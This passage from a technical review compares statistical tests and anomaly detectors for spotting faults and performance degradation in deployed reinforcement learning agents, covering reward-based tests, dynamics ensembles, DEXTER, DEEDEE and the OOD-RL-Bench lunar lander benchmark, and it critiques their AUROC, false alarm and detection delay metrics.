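The comparison controls the most important conditions. All six tests have the same false alarm rate, use the same recorded blocks, and have windows full of unchanged data when the change begins. With 100 runs per scenario, a detection rate of 100% has a 95% confidence interval from about 96% to 100%. The gap between this and the very low rates of the standard tests is far too large to be due to chance, at least for these three agents.

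The main results show the delay only for runs that ended in a detection, so a test that detects only the easiest cases can look fast. The appendix largely makes up for this with cumulative detection curves for each scenario, which readers can use to calculate the restricted mean delay.

A single point on a curve is much less informative. For example, Greenberg and Mannor state in their conference slides that MDT has a 40% chance of detecting a degradation within 10,000 steps. This is presumably for HalfCheetah, since blocks in the other environments last only 6,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, 10,000 steps is 10 episodes. With a horizon of 50 episodes, the restricted mean delay could then be anywhere from 6 to 34 episodes, depending on when the alarms came.

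The study uses only one trained agent per environment, and the appendix does not remove this limitation. Another agent's rewards may be steady at different time steps, which would change the weights and perhaps the ranking of the tests.

The choice of changes also favours the new tests. A higher action cost lowers the reward at every step where the agent uses force, which is close to the uniform fall for which UDT is optimal. Results were more mixed for changes in gravity or pole length, which also alter how the body moves. These results are more relevant than those for action cost to a tester who expects mainly mechanical faults.

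A highly sensitive test can also raise alarms for changes that do little harm. The cheetah in the running example has a control cost of 0.15 per step, so a 10% rise in the control cost lowers its return by 15 points per episode, or 0.3%. If returns have a standard deviation of 200, a test on the average of 50 returns at 5% significance would have a power of 13% against this loss. UDT may detect the change reliably, but a tester who tolerates losses of up to 2% would consider the alarm unnecessary.

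MDT is the safest of the six tests when a tester has only rewards and does not know what may change, because combining tests loses only modest power compared with missing a whole type of change. UDT is better when the likely changes lower rewards evenly.

### When rewards are not available

All these tests need the deployed system to compute a reward at every step, or at least to produce a regular performance signal. Later work has looked for substitutes. *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a performance-tracking detector and a measure called hindsight approximate reward, which uses only states and actions.

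Greenberg and Mannor explain that their method can also read other signals if a tester treats several measurements per step as if they were additional time steps and estimates one larger covariance matrix. Estimating the larger matrix requires more reference data. HalfCheetah's 17 observations, averaged into 40 values each, give 680 numbers per episode and a matrix with 231,540 distinct entries, compared with 820 for the rewards alone.

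## Monitors that read observations, actions and dynamics

A simulated cheetah under heavier gravity moves differently from the first step, even if its rewards don't show a loss for several episodes. Monitors that read observations and actions aim to detect such changes before the rewards drop, and they also work on systems that compute no reward. Such a monitor first calculates an anomaly score for each step, which is high when the data look unfamiliar. Researchers call the method that calculates this score a detector, and a tester turns it into a monitor by adding an alarm threshold.

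### What the detectors calculate

The simplest detectors measure how far an observation lies from familiar ones. If x is the observation, μ the average in the reference data and Σ the covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance in its squared form is

$$z=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Suppose two readings each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The score is 4.2 if both are 2, but 80 if one is 2 and the other is −2, because they almost never move in opposite directions. A density estimate serves the same purpose without assuming that normal data form a single elliptical cloud, but it works less well as the number of readings grows.

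Both methods score one moment at a time. If a sensor reports positions ten steps late, each reading is still a position the agent has often visited, so the score stays low. Other detectors therefore summarise a window of recent steps, for example by its average, variance and trend, and score the summary. This can reveal an unusual sequence of ordinary values, but the window takes time to fill with changed data.

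A detector can also use a dynamics model, usually a neural network trained on normal runs to predict the next observation. Under stronger gravity, the cheetah's body sinks faster than the model predicts, so the prediction error rises even when the posture also occurs in normal runs.

### AUROC

Most studies rank detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also known simply as the AUC. If Z₁ is the score of a random step from the changed environment and Z₀ that of a random unchanged step, then

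$$\text{AUROC}=P(Z_1>Z_0)+\tfrac12 P(Z_1=Z_0)$$

The measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It is convenient because it needs no alarm threshold, but without a threshold it does not determine the detection rate or the delay.

Two detectors can have the same average AUROC but different detection rates and delays. For example, one detector might separate normal steps from changed ones perfectly in half of the runs and do no better than chance in the other half, which gives an average AUROC of 0.75. Another might have normally distributed scores that rise by 0.95 standard deviations after the change in every run, which also gives an AUROC of 0.75. With a strict threshold, the first detector could raise an alarm at once in half of the runs but would miss the change in most of the others. The second would need a threshold 3.71 standard deviations above its mean score in the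 unchanged environment to keep its false alarm rate at 5% per 500 independent steps. It would then take about 340 steps, on average, to raise an alarm in every run.

### Detecting changes by prediction error

Danesh and Fern (2021) ran an early set of tests in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, using seven simulated robots and control tasks, including a version of HalfCheetah. For each one, they recorded 10,000 normal runs of a trained agent and 1,000 runs with each of eight faults, which began at a random time. Four faults corrupted the sensors, and four changed the dynamics, for example through wind or gravity. They avoided faults that soon make the agent fall or crash, because a crash is trivial to detect and the alarm should come before it.

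They also measured how much each fault reduced the agent's return, which several later studies omit. In HalfCheetah, the average return was 2,821 without a fault and between 1,947 and 2,151 with one, a drop of 24% to 31%.

Their main detector uses five neural networks, which use earlier observations to generate random samples of the next one. Each network draws eight samples, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the 40 samples and the actual observation. In HalfCheetah, the AUROC was 0.995 for sensor faults and 0.829 for changes in dynamics. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect, because the error had time to grow, but made a sensor shutdown harder to detect. It also lengthened the detection delay, since a monitor has to wait 10 steps to check a prediction 10 steps ahead.

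Danesh and Fern applied a CUSUM to the scores to raise alarms. In HalfCheetah, the alarm came an average of 7.3 steps after a sensor fault and 2.7 steps after a change in dynamics, although the sensor faults had the higher AUROC. The monitor also raised alarms at 10% to 12% of normal time points. If alarms at 12% of time points were independent, the average wait for one would be about 8 steps even if nothing had changed. A simpler detector, a random forest, took 10.5 steps to detect changes in dynamics and raised alarms at 14% of normal time points, for which the same calculation gives a wait of about 7 steps. Real false alarms come in clusters, so the actual waits are longer, but the delays are still weak evidence of fast detection. Danesh and Fern write that the false alarm rate has to fall by orders of magnitude.

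*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector made of an ensemble of neural networks. Each network receives the observation and the agent's action and outputs a probability distribution for the next observation. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, the detector draws samples from each network, and the score is the squared distance from the actual observation to the nearest sample. If the samples of a speed are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.2 and the actual speed is 5.3, the score is 0.1², or 0.01. The score is therefore low when the outcome is plausible under at least one network.

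### Noise that is correlated over time

A fault can be nearly undetectable one step at a time. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust on a camera lens, which distorts every image in a similar way instead of adding fresh random errors to each. To imitate such faults, they trained agents in environments with independent noise. At a random time in each test run, they then made every noise value depend on an earlier one, for example by

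$$Y_t=\varphi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

They kept the magnitude of the noise constant, so each noise value on its own looks as normal as before and only the sequence has changed. Keeping the magnitude constant requires a smaller random part ε. With φ at 0.95, the value in their illustration, ε needs 31% of its former standard deviation.

The detector DEXTER calculates 794 features from the last 10 values of each observation and scores them with an isolation forest. This method repeatedly splits the reference data at random values and gives a point a high anomaly score if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. DEXTER has one forest per observation and averages their scores.

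Unlike most work on these detectors, the study uses the same target false alarm rate for its monitors. For both DEXTER and the dynamics ensemble, a CUSUM adds up the excess of the score over its normal average. The alarm threshold is the value that this sum exceeds at some point in 1% of held-out normal episodes, much as BFAR sets a threshold for tests of rewards. The true false alarm rate may be somewhat higher, because the published pseudocode lets the sum fall below zero when calculating the threshold but not during monitoring. If the sum behaves like a random walk in normal episodes, this mismatch raises the rate from 1% to about 2%.

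In the simplest test, the observation consisted only of noise. The dynamics ensemble had an AUROC of about 0.5 and a detection time of 200 steps, the maximum. DEXTER had AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.83 for two kinds of correlation, with detection times of 20 and 28 steps. Neither monitor was always faster at detecting physical changes. In CartPole, the ensemble detected severe changes in 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER took 50 to 200. For mild changes, DEXTER took 42 to 48 steps and the ensemble 76 to 200.

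The two measures could also rank monitors in opposite orders. When a severe constant force acted on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.98 but almost never raised an alarm, while DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.69 and raised one after 55 steps. AUROC depends on typical scores, whereas the alarm threshold depends on the highest sums in normal episodes. The ensemble may have made a run of large errors in a few normal episodes, which would have raised its threshold.

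Nasvytis and colleagues treat misses in an unusual way when they calculate detection times. They count each miss as the full length of the episode, even if the change came shortly before the end. If onsets are spread evenly over a 200-step episode, the monitor has 100 steps on average to detect a change, but a miss counts as 200. This works like the penalty for missed outbreaks on some AMOC curves.

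Their light, medium and strong noise levels are named for how much the noise lowers the return, which is about 1%, 25% and 50%. These figures describe the independent noise that the agents trained with. They do not measure the loss from the later change in correlation that the monitors have to detect.

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns which transitions are likely and sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among held-out normal scores. If new and held-out scores are interchangeable, the rank limits the probability of a false alarm in one test, though not over a whole run. This limit requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

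### DEEDEE's two features

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 features with two. For each observation, their detector takes the last 10 values, x₁ to x₁₀, and calculates their mean and the similarity of the newest value to the others:

$$k=s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2\right)$$

The constants s and σ set the scale. The similarity equals s when all values are the same and approaches zero as the newest value moves away from the others. Isolation forests then score the two features, as in DEXTER.

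Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why this detector responds to correlated noise, even though neither feature measures correlation directly. A short calculation suggests that it responds because correlation changes both features. If the noise values are independent with variance v, the sum of squared differences averages 18v. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, as in the formula above, the sum averages 4v, so the similarity rises. The variance of the window's mean also rises, from 0.10v to 0.85v, because correlated errors cancel out less.

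In 12 tests with correlated sensor noise, DEEDEE's AUROC averaged 0.855 and DEXTER's 0.806. DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, the dynamics ensemble 4 minutes and DEXTER 20 minutes. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE outperformed the ensemble in all 12 tests, but in their table the ensemble scored higher for one kind of strong noise in Reacher, 0.87 against 0.82. The ensemble was also far better at detecting four of five severe physical faults in Reacher, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 compared with 0.65 to 0.72. DEEDEE's two features may be enough for correlated noise, but not for every fault. The study does not report false alarm rates or detection delays, and the delays cannot be inferred from training times.

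### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues published in July 2026, compares eight detectors on nine faults. One trained agent steers a simulated lunar lander using eight observations and four possible actions. Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps and tested them on 20 runs per fault. Every fault began at step 166, leaving 334 steps in which to detect it. The table gives averages over the nine faults, with each miss counted as a delay of 334 steps.

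| Detector | What the score measures | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics ensemble | distance to the nearest predicted sample | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window features | unusual statistics of recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Density estimate | rarity of the data | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | variance between the predictions of several models | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | error after compressing and restoring the data | 0.705 | 130.3 |
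| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the normal average | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | speed at which similar movements drift apart | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | accumulated deviation of one statistic | 0.495 | 145.5 |

No detector was best for every fault. Window features had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for noisy, missing and shuffled sensor readings. The density estimate had the highest AUROC (0.919) for a stuck actuator, which soon drives the lander into unusual states. The dynamics ensemble had the highest AUROC for all three changes in dynamics, but it reached just 0.636 for the one that altered the lander's movement only when the agent commanded the main engine.

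The ensemble's AUROC also depended on the severity of the fault. It was 0.927 when a fault multiplied every movement by 2.2 and 0.608 when the factor was 1.15.

### Why the best ranking came with the slowest alarms

The ensemble has the highest AUROC and the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to the ensemble's alarm threshold, which is the highest score on held-out normal data. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores.

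The choice of threshold can greatly change the probability of a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose that scores are independent and that a monitor runs for 334 steps without a fault. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99³³⁴, or about 97%. With a threshold at the highest of 3,000 held-out scores, a false alarm occurs only if the highest of all 3,334 scores is one of the 334 new ones, which has a probability of 334/3,334, or about 10%.

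Each delay in the table therefore depends on the detector's threshold as well as its signal. The ensemble's delay of 271.9 steps and the window features' delay of 49.2 steps do not show that one signal responds to faults sooner than the other. To compare the signals, a tester would have to set all eight thresholds to give the same false alarm rate per run.

Two results suggest that some of the fast alarms were false. When observations arrived late, window features had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than guessing, yet a mean detection delay of only 72.6 steps. For the fault tied to the main engine, CUSUM was the fastest detector, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.470. A monitor whose scores barely respond to a fault would probably raise an alarm about as soon without the fault. Mittag and colleagues also count the first alarm after onset and do not describe excluding runs that had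 an alarm before onset.

The alarm rates in clean runs would settle the matter. The benchmark program records them in its results files, but the paper does not report them. It does report a false positive rate at a different threshold, which the tester sets afterwards to catch 95% of the steps after onset. At that threshold, 38% of clean steps also trigger an alarm, for both the ensemble and the window features. A monitor needs only one alarm per change, so it can use a much stricter threshold.

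Equal false alarm rates might not make the ensemble fast in every environment. In the Reacher tests of Nasvytis and colleagues, the ensemble and DEXTER had the same target false alarm rate, but the ensemble missed nearly all cases of several faults, even though its scores ranked those cases above normal ones almost perfectly.

### Scores that drift in clean runs

A detector can reach a high AUROC without responding to any fault. Suppose the score is the number of the current step. If a fault begins at step 166, every step after onset has a higher score than every step before it, so comparing the two groups gives an AUROC of 1.

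The Lyapunov detector had a milder form of this problem. When Mittag and colleagues compared the steps before and after fault onset, its AUROC was 0.901. When they labelled clean runs as if a fault had begun at step 166, the AUROC was still 0.812, because the score rises during a run even without a fault.

To remove this effect, they pair each faulty run with a clean run that has the same random seed, and compare only the steps after onset. The step counter then has an AUROC of 0.5, because its scores are identical in both runs. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, while the ensemble's falls only from 0.935 to 0.874. The table above uses these corrected values.

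Danesh and Fern, Nasvytis et al., and Aljaafari et al. all compare steps before the fault's onset with steps after it, so drift may have distorted some of their AUROCs. Starting the fault at a random time does not prevent this, because late steps are still more likely than early ones to follow the onset.

The correction is imperfect when a fault affects a live run. If a fault slows the lander's descent, for example, the faulty and clean landers are in different phases of flight at step 250, so a detector whose score depends on the phase can separate the two runs even if every state is familiar. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences of the fault in the comparison.

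A deployed monitor has no clean run to compare with. To handle drift, it can instead use a separate threshold for each part of the episode, or convert each score to a p-value based on reference data from the same part, as Greenberg and Mannor do for rewards.

Mittag and colleagues present the lander results as a worked example of their benchmark rather than a general ranking of detectors, which is appropriate because the results come from one agent, one environment and one fixed onset. The benchmark also scores fault detection without measuring how much each fault reduces return, so it cannot show which detector is best at detecting degradation.

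### Is an interaction measure 4.4 times faster than rewards?

Hafez and colleagues claim that their monitor of observations and actions detects changes 4.4 times faster than a monitor of rewards. It uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information MI is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. If S is the observation, A the action and S′ the next observation, their main measure is

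$$P=\frac{MI(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

If the observation and the action are independent coin tosses and the next observation records both results, the next observation has 2 bits of entropy. The observation and action together explain all of it, so P is 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5, the highest possible value. If the action copies the observation, the next observation has only 1 bit of entropy, and P is 1/3. If the next observation is independent of both the observation and the action, P is 0. For trained HalfCheetah agents, P averaged 0.33 in normal conditions.

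The monitor calculates P over windows of 300 steps, with a new window every 50 steps. It also tracks three related signals: the uncertainty about the next observation when the observation and action are known, the uncertainty about the observation and action when the next observation is known, and the difference between the two. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the four signals moves more than three standard deviations from its average over the first 14 episodes. The reward monitor applies the same rule to one signal, the average reward in each window.

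Hafez and colleagues tested 21 agents under eight changes, a total of 168 trials. The four-signal monitor detected 89.3% of the changes, with a median delay of 42 windows, or about two episodes. The reward monitor detected 44.0%, with a median of 184 windows, or about nine episodes. With 21 agents, the choice of agents is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

However, the design did not equalize the false alarm rates. The 36 episodes after onset contain 120 windows that do not overlap. If these windows were independent and normally distributed, one signal would raise a false alarm in about 28% of unchanged runs, and four independent signals would do so in about 73%. The four signals are related, so their combined rate should lie between these values, although overlapping windows would increase all of these rates. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms on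 separate unchanged runs.

The reward monitor uses one signal, so it is fairer to compare it with P alone. P detected 73.2% of the changes with a median delay of 74 windows, and the reward monitor's delay was about 2.5 times as long. Chance is unlikely to explain P's short delay, because under the same assumptions, chance alarms from one signal would have a median delay of about 330 windows.

The treatment of misses has the opposite effect, making the reward monitor's delay look shorter. The reward monitor missed 56% of the changes, so a median over all trials would equal the evaluation horizon or be undefined. The reported median of 184 windows must therefore cover only the trials in which it detected the change, which means the two monitors' medians cover different sets of trials. A restricted mean delay for both monitors would include the misses.

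The reward monitor is also a weak baseline. Rewards are normally low at the start of an episode, which widens the monitor's normal range and can hide small losses of reward. The weighted tests of Greenberg and Mannor account for such differences between time steps and would be a stronger baseline.

The most important gap is that Hafez and colleagues do not report how much return the agents lost under each change. The changes were noise of 1%, 3% or 4% on the actions, noise of 1% or 3% on the observations, a horizontal force of 5 or 10 newtons on the body, and a 10% increase in gravity. Some of these may have been harmless, and a force in the running direction could even have made the cheetah faster. If four of the eight changes left the return intact, a perfect monitor of degradation would raise an alarm in only 50% of the trials, and the reward monitor's 44% would be close to that. The experiment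 is good evidence that the interaction measure responds to small physical changes, but it does not establish that the measure detects degradation more often or sooner.

### When an early alarm is worth its cost

An earlier alarm can be worthwhile even if it brings some unnecessary ones. Suppose a monitor of movements detects a harmful change after two episodes and a monitor of rewards detects it after nine. If the change reduces return by 2,000 points per episode, the earlier alarm prevents a loss of 14,000 points. Suppose also that each alarm stops the robot for an inspection, which loses the return from two normal episodes, or 9,700 points. The earlier alarm is then worthwhile if it brings one unnecessary alarm, but not if it brings two. If the change reduces return by only 45 points per episode, the earlier alarm prevents a loss of 315 points, which is less than the loss from one unnecessary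 alarm.

The frequency of harmless changes therefore matters as much as the delay. Suppose the monitor of movements behaves like monitor A in the earlier example, which raised alarms after 72 harmless changes in a set with 20 harmful ones. There would then be 3.6 unnecessary inspections for each harmful change, which together would lose about 35,000 points. The monitor of rewards would be the better choice if it raised few alarms after harmless changes. The case for the monitor of movements is stronger if a fall during the seven extra episodes could destroy the robot.

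The comparison also changes if the response to the first alarm loses fewer points than an inspection. For example, the operator could run the robot at reduced speed until a reward monitor has collected enough data to confirm or rule out a loss. If this loses 1,000 points per alarm, the 3.6 unnecessary alarms lose 3,600 points, well below the 14,000 that the early warning could save. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the robot keeps losing some return until the reward monitor confirms the problem.
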